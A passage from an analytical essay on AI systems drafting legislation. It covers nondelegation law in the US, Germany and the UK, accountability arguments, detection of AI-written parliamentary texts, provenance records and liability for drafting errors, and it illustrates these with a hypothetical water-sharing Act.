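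Rabanos and Spaić therefore seem right that a drafter needs no intention, but they don't show that legislation can be made without a decision to adopt it. The doubtful claim about models' minds is also less important, because even a model with intentions could not make law just by writing a bill, any more than a human drafter can.

A judge who has to settle the notice period can't get legislative intent from the model, but she can read the answers the ministers gave to the drafting system's list of gaps, if someone kept them. Otherwise she has to work from the wording and general purpose of the Act, as she often does with laws that people wrote.

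A machine's text could become law without anyone adopting it if a higher legal rule gave the machine the power to make law. Rabanos and Spaić say that legal authority always depends on a legal rule that confers it. Whether a legislature may pass such a rule depends on the constitution.

### Nondelegation in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress all the legislative powers that the document grants, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give these powers away. But Congress can't settle every detail itself, so the courts let it leave some decisions to government agencies if the statute contains an "intelligible principle". The statute must make clear the general policy the agency has to pursue and the limits of its authority.

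This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has upheld laws that directed officials to set "fair and equitable" prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). The National Constitution Center notes that since 1935 almost all the justices have either applied the nondelegation doctrine leniently or said that courts can't readily enforce it.

The rule for private bodies is stricter. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It objected that private businesses would be regulating their own competitors. Congress then changed the scheme so that boards of producers only proposed prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court accepted this version in 1940.

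The approval can be very light, as the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows. US phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor households, rural areas, schools and others. A private non-profit company forecasts the fund's expenses and adds up the phone companies' own revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the share of revenue each company must pay, which was 25.2 per cent in early 2022. The challengers said that the commission rubber-stamped the figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It found it sufficient that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

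No court seems to have applied these doctrines to an AI system. If a model proposed a rule and an agency issued it, the arrangement would probably satisfy them, because the model's role is no greater than the private company's. A law that let a technology company's system issue rules with no agency overseeing it would probably fail. The company may have competitors that those rules could harm, even though the system itself has none.

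The outcome is harder to predict if an agency runs the system itself. A court might treat the system's output as the agency's own decision and ask only whether the statute contains an intelligible principle. But the Constitution also prescribes how the government must appoint anyone who holds a continuing office with "significant authority", so that those who carry out the law answer to elected officials. A court might not let an agency avoid this requirement by giving an official's powers to a program.

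The timing of the approval may matter too. A federal law lets a private authority investigate and punish people who break horse racing rules, and its penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspends them. One federal appeals court found that later review was not enough, partly because people might settle before they got it. Another upheld the law, at least on its face, because every penalty was open to review and the FTC could tighten its control. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that both sides had asked the Supreme Court to take up the matter. A ruling would also affect any private AI system whose decisions applied immediately and could be reversed only afterwards.

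### Germany and the United Kingdom

Article 80 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows a statute to give the power to make regulations to the federal government, a federal minister or the governments of the states. The statute must define the content, purpose and scope of the power. A statute that gave this power directly to an AI system would give it to a recipient that Article 80 does not list.

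Parliament could amend the list with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. But Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects certain basic principles, including that all state authority comes from the people. Article 80 does not stop a minister from using a model to draft a regulation that she then considers and issues.

The United Kingdom has no written constitution that limits Parliament, and its courts do not strike down Acts. Parliament could therefore legally pass an Act that lets a program make water regulations, although voters and members might object. Without such an Act, a minister who holds a power must use it herself or through her officials, whom the courts treat as acting for her. It is unsettled whether the courts would treat software the same way. If a model chose the threshold for a dry year and the minister signed the regulations without considering it, a court might decide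 that she had not exercised her power.

### Giving reasons for a rule

Agencies also have duties under ordinary statutes. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". To avoid this, agencies must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for their rules. Orbea and Froude's *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* describes this as requiring agencies to show their work. A rule can fail, for example, because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

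Suppose a US agency has to define a dry year for the water bill, and a model recommends a threshold of 75 per cent of average rainfall. Farmers comment that in the milder years Lowland would pay more than the water is worth. If the agency doesn't address this in its explanation, a court could strike down the rule no matter who wrote it. But suppose the model writes the whole explanation, including a good answer to the farmers, and the official signs it without reading it.

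In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis think this could be unlawful too. They read the law as requiring officials to think through the problem and consider significant comments, not just publish a text that looks as though they had. They also cite court decisions that require agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models they rely on.

Ascher and Lewis apply this to a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that rate, reviewing all 50,000 responses to the British water review would take about eight minutes.

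A contributor to Notice & Comment, the legal blog that published their argument, expects less scrutiny from courts. The Act does not prohibit any tool, and if a rule is well supported and answers the main objections, a court probably won't examine how the agency used AI unless something else makes it suspicious. Cary Coglianese writes on the same blog that officials setting a new limit on ozone pollution, for example, could get help from AI but would still have to review the evidence, compare alternatives and develop their own reasons.

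These views conflict less than they seem to, because Ascher and Lewis describe what the law may require of officials, while the first contributor predicts what a court will notice. The prediction seems right for most cases, because people who challenge a rule rarely find out how long an official spent reading it.

Officials may also be unable to explain why a model recommended a rule. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, cites the observation that even engineers can't always say how an advanced model reached its result. This matters less if the officials have their own reasons for the rule. If their only reason is that the model recommended it, the published explanation may be one the model wrote to fit the rule.

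The same signature could therefore satisfy the Constitution and still violate the Act, because it shows that the agency kept the power to refuse but not that anyone considered the evidence.

Supporters of deregulation have reason to worry about this too. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* points out that agencies are usually held to the reasoning they publish with a final rule. A judge who finds an AI error in her own opinion can withdraw and correct it, but an agency may lose the whole rule over an easily fixed mistake.

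No court seems to have ruled yet on an AI-drafted regulation, including any from the Department of Transportation's plan to use Gemini. The closest ruling is a May 2026 decision on the humanities grants that DOGE staff ended after consulting ChatGPT. According to Ascher, the government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The court took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected the defence, because the staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers.

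The court decided the case on free speech and equal protection grounds, so it did not settle how much thought officials must give to a rule. But it treated the officials who adopted the machine's text as responsible for it, much as the intention behind a law comes from the body that adopts it.

### The democratic argument

A legislature might have the right to let a machine decide and still be wrong to do it. The main argument against has two premises and a conclusion:

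1. People who are bound by a law must be able to hold its makers to account.
2. Voters cannot remove an AI system from office.
3. An AI system must therefore not make the decisive choice about what the law will be.

The first premise is too strong. Unelected judges shape the law in many countries, and the weather office in the water bill is useful because voters cannot remove it for declaring a dry year. A more plausible version is that someone whom voters can remove must be able to overrule the decision. But then the conclusion no longer follows, because a legislature could switch off the AI system and repeal its rules, and voters could remove members who failed to do so.

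The argument also depends on the premise that the power to repeal a law is weaker than the power to refuse to pass it. Suppose the legislature has two chambers, and one wants a dry-year threshold of 75 per cent while the other wants 60. Neither threshold could pass as a bill. But if an AI system has the power to set the threshold and chooses 75, that rule stays in force, because repealing it would also require both chambers. The system has then settled a dispute between elected representatives by making a law that one chamber would have voted down.

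Ministers who make regulations have the same advantage, but they have to defend their choices in public and can lose their jobs over them. If a system makes thousands of rules, voters get one vote every few years to object to all of them.

With the extra premise, the argument is strong when people disagree about values, for example about whether Lowland's orchards or City's households should go short, but weak when the law already supplies a formula and the system only does the arithmetic.

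In Notice & Comment, the law professor Bridget Dooling objects instead that AI systems "are not capable of making values-laden policy decisions". Future systems might be capable of this, but the accountability objection would remain, because voters couldn't vote out a system, however good its judgment.

Some lawyers find a similar argument in the law of agency. An article from the Federalist Society treats Congress as the people's agent and says that an agent chosen for its particular qualities can't pass its task to someone else. Applied strictly, this rule would also prohibit much of what human agencies do. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* (Froomkin, 2024) reads the Constitution less strictly, arguing that the nondelegation doctrine exists to stop Congress from losing its legislative power, not from using agencies to achieve its aims. On that reading, the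 two chambers' difficulty in taking back the threshold would matter more than their having delegated it.

### Staff and lobbyists already write laws

The usual reply to objections against AI drafting is that elected members rarely write laws themselves. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* compares AI drafting tools with the staff, interns and lobbyists on whom members already rely. People still propose, debate and vote on the law. People also make drafting mistakes. In 2015, a typo in a 900-page Act nearly brought down the US health care reforms.

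The article approves of Rosário's use of ChatGPT but not of his silence about it. His ordinance, on replacing water meters, passed unanimously. For small jobs like this, AI could be especially useful to a legislator with no staff, who might otherwise take a ready-made text from a lobbyist.

A member who votes for a bad clause is just as responsible for it whether an intern or a model wrote it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks elected members must write every word. But comparing a model to a lobbyist is less reassuring, since many people already dislike how much of the law lobbyists write.

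Unlike a model, a staff member can resign rather than draft something she thinks is illegal. She also works for one legislator or one party, while the same model may be drafting for the government and the opposition at once.

Schneier on Security describes a greater concern, that powerful people will use AI to advance their own interests. In the United Arab Emirates, which has no direct elections of legislators, an AI system would give hereditary rulers a new tool for writing and enforcing the policies they prefer, without taking any choice away from voters. The democratic argument about machines hardly applies there, because the people who make the decisive choices were never accountable to voters.

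The article also argues that AI is unlikely to make lawmaking much faster, because amending a bill and reaching agreement take longer than drafting it. It predicts that AI will instead make laws more complex, with separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. That would make it much harder for legislators to know what they are voting for.

### When a vote is a formality

If human approval makes an AI draft legitimate, the people approving it must be able to change the result. The councillors in Porto Alegre didn't know who had written the short text about water meters, but they could read it and decide whether they wanted it.

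A committee with 20 hours to consider a bill containing 1,000 special cases has 72 seconds for each. Its members may still make a real choice about the general policy, but most of the special cases will become law because the system proposed them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that agencies should not rely on a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A committee could adopt the same limit. For example, a lawyer who can check a rule against one court decision can hardly check it against all of them.

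Expecting every member to read every clause is unrealistic. In most parliaments, members follow their party or the colleagues who sit on the relevant committee. That can be enough if somebody accountable made each important choice and other members had a chance to object. But if the minister, the committee and the party leaders each assume that another of them has checked the dry-year threshold, and none has, the model has set it.

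Counting amendments won't reliably show whether this has happened. In the case about the phone companies' fund, the Supreme Court noted that the commission could have had innocent reasons for rarely changing the private company's figures. The company might have discussed them with the commission beforehand, or its task might have been too narrow to cause many disputes. Likewise, a parliament that never amends an AI's drafts may have settled everything in its instructions to the AI.

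A legislature could learn more about whether members understand a bill by asking them a few questions shortly before the vote, such as whether the threshold is 60 or 75 per cent and who declares a dry year. If the members responsible for the bill do no better than chance, their vote on those points is a formality. Members might dislike being tested, and they could memorise the answers without thinking about them.

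Separate votes on the main choices would probably work better. The drafting system could prepare a complete bill for each threshold, so that members could reject the 75 per cent threshold without also rejecting the water deal. Preparing two full versions used to take drafters a lot of extra work, so this is one way AI could give legislators more choice.

### Which acts a machine could perform

A machine can research a law, draft it and propose changes to it, provided that a person or body with the legal power then decides. The American, German and British rules described above do not seem to forbid this. A legislature can also write a formula into the law and let a program calculate the result. If the Act specifies that Upland's release grows steadily as rainfall falls from 320 to 280 millimetres, using a program to calculate each August's release creates no new policy.

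Under current law, a machine could not cast the final vote on an Act in any of the three countries. A German statute could not directly give an AI system the power to make regulations, and in the United States a private company's system could not issue them without an agency that has authority over it. The democratic argument also implies that elected representatives should decide who goes short of water, even in the United Kingdom, where Parliament might have the legal power to delegate that decision.

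It is disputed whether an official's silence could count as approval, for example if regulations written by an AI system took effect after 14 days unless the minister objected. Under the FCC's rules, the phone companies' rate was also "deemed approved" after 14 days, but the Supreme Court stressed that the commission had by then already reviewed the figures and set the rate itself. A minister who only stayed silent would not have made such a decision.

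It is also unclear how much discretion a machine could have within limits set by the legislature. Suppose the water Act let a government system move the dry-year threshold between 58 and 62 per cent, depending on how full the reservoir was. An American court might well accept this, since the Act would set both the policy and the boundaries. The range is narrow, but in a year when rainfall was exactly 60 per cent of the average, the system's setting would decide whether Lowland and City got their water and owed Upland 70 million.

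## Disclosure, records and responsibility for mistakes

When the Porto Alegre council passed its ordinance on water meters in 2023, only Ramiro Rosário knew that ChatGPT had written it. According to Rabanos and Spaić, he said afterwards that it would have been unfair to the city's people to risk losing the measure just because of who or what wrote it. Earlier that year, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models, including ChatGPT. Section 3 of the bill disclosed this and stated that readers should attribute any errors to the human authors, not the language model.

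### What disclosure is for

A member who knows that a model wrote a clause can look for the faults models are prone to, such as citations of laws that don't exist, and can ask who chose the policy.

Rosário's fear of prejudice was reasonable. The German thesis experiments found that people mark down a passage when they think a machine wrote it. In a poll commissioned by The Economist, British voters strongly disapproved of politicians using AI to write, especially speeches, followed by policy papers. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) found that nearly half of UK respondents also opposed parliamentarians using AI assistants. A member who expects this reaction has a reason to vote against a bill labelled as written with AI, or not to disclose that she used AI to write her own.

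None of this evidence measures how disclosure affects a vote. Nobody can know what the Porto Alegre council would have done with disclosure, and Finegold's bill had not come to a vote when Rabanos and Spaić wrote. A parliament could test the effect by giving the same draft, with a few planted defects, to two groups of members' advisers and telling only one group that AI wrote it. If that group rejected the draft more often, the result would show that disclosure improves scrutiny if the group also found more defects, and that it causes prejudice if not.

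Even then, hiding the origin would be a poor remedy, because it would let one member decide for all the others that the origin doesn't matter. It would be better to state whether a model, a ministry or a lobbyist wrote each clause. The AI label would then stand out less, and members would also learn which clauses came from lobbyists. Finegold's notice was honest, but it did not identify which clauses ChatGPT had worked on.

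### Looking for undisclosed AI text

AI use is sometimes disclosed by accident. In June 2026 the office of US Representative Anna Paulina Luna published an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded:", according to Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*. Usually there is no such clue, and researchers have to estimate AI use from the style of the text.

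Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a detector for the British and Swedish parliaments. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT, had a model summarise each one, and then had models write new texts from the summaries, much as a busy politician might. The detector learned to tell the two sets apart by giving a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is

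(uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) ÷ (uses in both).

A phrase that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, which training then adjusts. The detector adds up the weights of the phrases in a new text, plus a constant, and classes the text as AI-written if the total is zero or more. Anyone whose text is classed as AI-written can see which words raised the total, which most commercial detectors don't allow.

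Suvanto and colleagues ran the detector on 4,209 British texts and 13,565 Swedish ones.

| Share of texts flagged | UK, 2021 | UK, January–April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

They also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude", and found none that disclosed using AI.

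The 2021 figures are a check on the detector, because almost nobody in a parliament could have used a language model then. In testing, the detector wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of British human-written paragraphs, so a human text of ten paragraphs would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted only paragraphs with high scores, which reduced the false flags in 2021 to 2.4 per cent of texts. If the false-flag rate is still the same and the detector misses no AI-written text, the true British figure for 2026 is about 13 per cent. It could be higher, since the detector was trained on the output of only two models and may miss text from others.

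The Economist used a commercial detector, Pangram, and estimated that AI drafted one in ten of the words spoken in UK parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. Its maker claims a false-positive rate of one in 24,000, and the detector flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT. Most of the heaviest users responded with surprise and denial, but Steve Yemm, a Labour member, said his office used AI tools to prepare speeches within parliamentary guidelines.

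The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten ran a year's proposals from members of parliament through the AI detector Pangram, according to Rognsvåg's *Aftenposten: SV vil begrense KI, men bruker det mest* (2026). Pangram detected AI text in 112 of the 325 proposals and rated five as entirely AI-written. One of those five, from the Socialist Left Party, called for better labelling of AI content but had no label itself. Pangram has since also rated some ministers' answers to parliament as entirely AI-written, according to Dagen's *KI-detektor* (2026).

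### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers count. If ten members each give a speech of ten equally long paragraphs, and each lets AI write one paragraph, AI appears in 100 per cent of the speeches and writes 10 per cent of the words, but no speech is mostly AI-written. In the study by Suvanto and colleagues, the choice of measure changes which of the two countries ranks higher, because Sweden has more texts flagged as a whole and the UK has more with a flagged paragraph.

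Dutch journalists found that 68 of 150 lawmakers had given at least one speech in a year in which AI wrote at least half of the text, according to News' *Nearly half of Dutch lawmakers used AI-generated text in parliamentary speeches* (2026). This doesn't mean that AI wrote nearly half of the speeches, because a single speech was enough for a lawmaker to be counted.

AI use also varies with the kind of text. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker's informal first analysis with Pangram, found that AI had largely written about 3 per cent of speeches on the floor of the US Congress, but 26 per cent of the written remarks that members add to the record. In a sample of Belgian lawmakers' written questions, AI had written 22.5 per cent entirely and another 20.4 per cent partly, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian lawmakers are increasingly using AI to write questions for government*.

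The British texts are written statements, though LBC's *Concern for accuracy* calls them speeches and Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* calls them motions. Written statements normally come from ministers and their departments, so they are poor evidence about ordinary members.

Detectors also give different estimates. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, used his own company's detector and estimated AI use in floor remarks at 12.2 per cent for 2026, about four times Decker's figure. The two analyses cover different periods and use different thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the gap is detector error.

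Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Bruker KI til å avsløre om KI har skrevet politikken*, argues that detectors are too unreliable to support the Norwegian headlines. He ran a professor's newspaper column through two other detectors, and both classified it as AI-written. He treats this as a mistake but does not show that the professor wrote without AI, and a failure of those tools would not prove that Pangram fails too. If Pangram's claimed error rate held for Norwegian proposals, even one false flag among 325 would be unlikely. But the rate is the company's own figure, and Aftenposten's sample can't confirm it.

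His other objection is stronger. Mirell Høyer-Berntsen, one of the members behind the Socialist Left proposal, said they had used AI to rework existing party policy, not to generate the content. A detector can't show whether that is true, because a party's own policy and an invented one look the same once a model has written them up. Decker found no sign that AI had changed the policy content of substantive bills in Congress, which fits her account, although he relied on another model to judge the bills.

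### A record for each provision

A provenance record can show what a detector can't. It is a log of where each provision of a draft came from and who or what changed it. For the water bill, the entry for the definition of a dry year might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | Section 2, "dry year", version 7 |
| Current text | Rainfall from January to June below 60 per cent of the 1991–2020 average, as the national weather office declares |
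| Instruction | Question 4 on the list of gaps. All three ministers answered "60 per cent" on 3 March |
| Offers | Upland asked for 75 per cent in offer 9. The mediator proposed 60 in offer 12 (sealed) |
| Sources | Weather office rainfall tables, and the Reservoir Act as in force on 1 March |
| Model | Name and exact version, with a copy of its system instructions and the prompt |
| Changes | Version 5: the model wrote "the previous twenty years". Version 6: a named drafter changed this to a fixed period, because the test with two dry years in a row had failed. Version 7: she added the weather office |
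| Human decisions | The drafter approved the wording on 9 March after 50 minutes. The ministers approved the fixed period and the weather office on 11 March |

The entry shows that the ministers chose the threshold and that a person corrected the model's average. It contains the model's inputs and outputs, but not the model's explanation of its choices, which the model may have invented afterwards.

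Software can fill in most of the fields automatically, which reduces the extra work that drafters will object to. Any change to a right, duty or power needs an entry, however small it looks, but punctuation fixes don't.

An auditor can test the record by picking 50 random phrases from a bill and trying to trace each one to an instruction and a named person. She should also secretly alter an old entry to see whether anyone notices.

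### What can stay secret

This record contains the information Upland most wants, including Lowland's limit of 60 million and the true value of the water to City, so publishing it during the talks would ruin the negotiation. But the ministers can reveal from the start that AI agents are taking part, which models they use and who must approve a deal, without giving away anyone's limit.

Before the legislature votes, a committee should see the offers in confidence, because otherwise it can't tell whether Upland's minister accepted 7 out of a possible 35. The public should see them too, but probably not straight away, because the regions will bargain again and each could use the other's old limit against it. The offers could stay sealed until the parties next renegotiate the payments, or for ten years at most, so that ministers can't extend the secrecy indefinitely. What City told the mediator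 in confidence should stay closed unless City agrees or a court orders its release, because parties will be less frank with the next mediator if they expect disclosure.

Secrecy must not extend to the meaning of the law. If a judge or an official will use the ministers' answers to interpret "dry year", the answers have to be public when the Act takes effect.

The keeper of a sealed record could also rewrite it before it opens. To prevent this, a program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's entries and publish only the code. Changing a single character of the entries would produce a different code, so when the record opens, anyone can recalculate the code and compare. The program should add a long random string to the entries before calculating the code, because otherwise Upland could calculate the codes for every plausible limit until one matched. The hash proves only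 that nobody has changed the entries since that day, not that the official who made them entered the truth.

### The rules parliaments have now

Existing rules require much less than this. According to TechCentral.ie, European Parliament staff have had to disclose when they use AI for their work since 2024, but members don't have to do so for speeches or amendments. The Parliament's administration is preparing guidelines that would call for being open about AI use, checking its output thoroughly and keeping confidential documents off public platforms. Binding rules for members may require changing the Parliament's Rules of Procedure.

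The distinction is odd, because a member's amendment can become law, unlike most staff documents. Members may defend it by saying that voters can remove them and not their staff, but voters can judge a member's use of AI only if they know about it.

Suvanto and colleagues report that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with "the tool and version used". The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, has also published guidelines, and both sets are advisory. If a model later turns out to have a fault, officials can use such labels to find every document it was used on. The labels do not show what the model did in each document, such as whether it corrected the spelling or chose a threshold.

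Norway's parliament lets members ask AI for a draft or a structure, provided a person then revises the text. According to LBC, the UK Parliament's rules do not ban AI.

The EU's AI Act probably doesn't fill the gap. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no separate category for agents, and that a system's duties depend on its field, its actions and whose rights it affects. The strictest duties, including keeping logs and providing for human oversight, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An annex lists the main high-risk uses, which include helping judges to interpret the law and trying to influence how people vote in elections, but not drafting legislation. The annex also covers safety components in the water supply, so software that controls the dam's gates could face stricter rules than software that drafts the law on when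 to open them.

Under Article 50 of the Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. This doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A parliament that reviews its bills could probably rely on that exception.

A parliament could make disclosure a condition of submitting a bill or amendment. Clerks would return any text that lacked a statement of its origin. The parliament should enforce the rule by auditing a random sample of records rather than by running an AI-text detector. Suvanto and colleagues cite concerns that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language. A member also can't easily disprove an accusation based on style.

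### When an agent gives away too much

Suppose Lowland's agent tells Upland that two days' notice of any cut in the flow is enough, although the agent's mandate requires a month. No law exists yet, so this is largely an ordinary question about agents.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a principal is generally bound if it gave the agent authority, or if its own words or conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that it had. Under a US statute from 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if Lowland had told Upland that its agent could settle notice periods, Upland could argue that Lowland was bound by the notice period the agent agreed to.

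Governments often have more protection than companies when their agents make mistakes. In 1947 the US Supreme Court refused to make a federal agency pay for a wheat crop after its local agent had wrongly told the farmers that their insurance covered it. The rule protects public money, but the farmers who trusted the agent bore the loss. The fairer solution is for the regions to agree before the talks that only a minister's signature counts, so that the concession binds nobody.

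Lowland's ministry operates the agent, so it should answer to Upland and to its own legislature for the agent's mistakes, whatever their internal cause. It can then use the record to find that cause. Perhaps an official typed "2" instead of "30" in the mandate, or dismissed a warning. If she had 90 seconds for each warning, the manager who set that pace is more to blame than she is.

The vendor may also be at fault, for example if it changed the model without telling anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an argument by the law professor Christina Lee that developers are "shadow principals", who continue to influence an agent after someone else has started using it but fit none of agency law's categories. Until courts settle how the law treats developers, the ministry has to rely on its contract with the vendor. The contract should forbid unannounced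 changes and require the vendor to keep logs and hand them over after an incident.

In California, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute whether its own conduct caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

### When the mistake is already law

Suppose the ministers chose 60 per cent, but the Act says 75. In the first summer, rainfall is 70 per cent of the average, so Lowland has to pay 55 million for water worth 40 million and loses 15 million. Who should be held responsible depends on where the record shows the number changed.

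| What the record shows | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The ministers answered "75" and later regretted it | The ministers, since the drafting was correct |
| An official copied the answer wrongly | The ministry |
| The model changed the number and a drafter approved it | The drafting office, which may have a claim against the vendor |
| A committee amended the number | The member who proposed the amendment and those who voted for it |

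In every case the legislature passed the text and shares the political responsibility. Getting money from any of them is much harder.

Legislators usually can't be held legally liable for mistakes in the laws they pass. The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents English courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and the US Constitution protects what members of Congress say and do as legislators. The US Supreme Court has extended this protection to aides who help with legislative work. This immunity is justified because a company that disliked a law could otherwise sue the people who voted for it. Voters and colleagues can still punish a careless member, but that doesn't compensate anyone for their losses.

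An irrigation district that had to contribute to the 55 million could try suing the vendor, but it has no contract with the vendor. The vendor would also argue that the legislature read the clause and chose to enact it. California's new rule would not prevent this defence, because the vendor would be blaming people rather than the AI. The Regulatory Review also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch to treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. This might help establish fault, but the district would still have to show that it had suffered a legal wrong, which is difficult when an Act of the legislature required the payment.

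Legislators' immunity may even protect the AI system's vendor. In 1973 the US Supreme Court held that a consultant to a congressional committee shared the members' immunity for work on the committee's report. No court seems to have decided whether a software vendor could claim the same immunity.

The European Union is an exception. Its Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that a member state can owe compensation for legislation that breaches EU law, if the law it broke was meant to give people rights and the breach was serious enough and directly caused the loss. An honest mistake may not qualify. In 1996 the court refused compensation when the UK had misread an unclear directive in good faith.

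The simplest arrangement would be for the state to compensate people who lose money through a proven drafting error, and then recover what it can from the vendor. It may not recover much, because many vendors would refuse unlimited liability or charge heavily for it. Virginia's contract with Vulcan was worth $150,000, and a vendor that limited its liability to that amount would cover 1 per cent of a $15 million loss. A government deciding whether AI drafting saves money should therefore count these losses among its own costs.

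### Correcting an Act

A legislature can let its clerks correct a misnumbered cross-reference, but changing 75 to 60 moves millions between regions, so it should require a vote even when everyone agrees that the 75 was a slip. Estonia's parliament needed about two months to close its gambling tax loophole, and a water error found in July can't wait that long. Legislatures that use AI drafting should have a fast correction procedure, limited to errors that can be proved from the provenance record.

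In 2000 the UK's highest court held that judges may correct a plain drafting mistake if they are sure of the provision's purpose, that it fails to achieve that purpose because of an oversight, and of the substance of what Parliament would have enacted without the mistake. A good record would make all three easier to prove. But people who relied on the published number could not have known about a sealed record, so judges should be reluctant to use one against them.

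A sunset clause makes an Act expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so someone has to review the text again. If every Act had one, the reviewers would soon be overwhelmed. A legislature that passed 100 Acts a year, each lasting five years, would have 100 to renew in the sixth year and 200 in the eleventh, on top of its new bills. Expiry can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. It makes more sense to limit sunsets to the riskiest provisions, such as the dry-year definition, and to set the expiry date in November, when no crops depend on them.

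Repealing an Act ends its effect for the future but usually leaves past rights and debts unchanged, as is the default in the UK. If Lowland has already paid its 55 million, the repealing Act has to provide for repayment, and Upland may already have spent the money.

### People who relied on the text

Correcting the mistake can harm people who relied on it. Suppose someone discovers the error in June, when rainfall looks likely to finish at 70 per cent. Lowland's farmers have already spent 4 million on seed that needs the August water, because the Act guaranteed that water in any year when rainfall was below 75 per cent. An immediate correction would save Lowland 15 million but make the seed worthless.

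The legislature could leave the wrong number in force until next year, which would protect the farmers at a cost of 15 million. It would do better to correct the number now and pay them the 4 million. Upland might ask for compensation as well, since it expected to gain 20 million from the release. It has a fair claim to any money it spent preparing the dam, but a weak one to a profit its own minister never agreed to.

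Some people notice a mistake early and try to exploit it. A farmer who knew about the wrong number and planted crops that need a lot of water to collect compensation should get nothing, but it would be very hard to prove what he knew. The government can avoid most such disputes by publishing a notice as soon as it confirms an error and compensating people only for money they spent before the notice.
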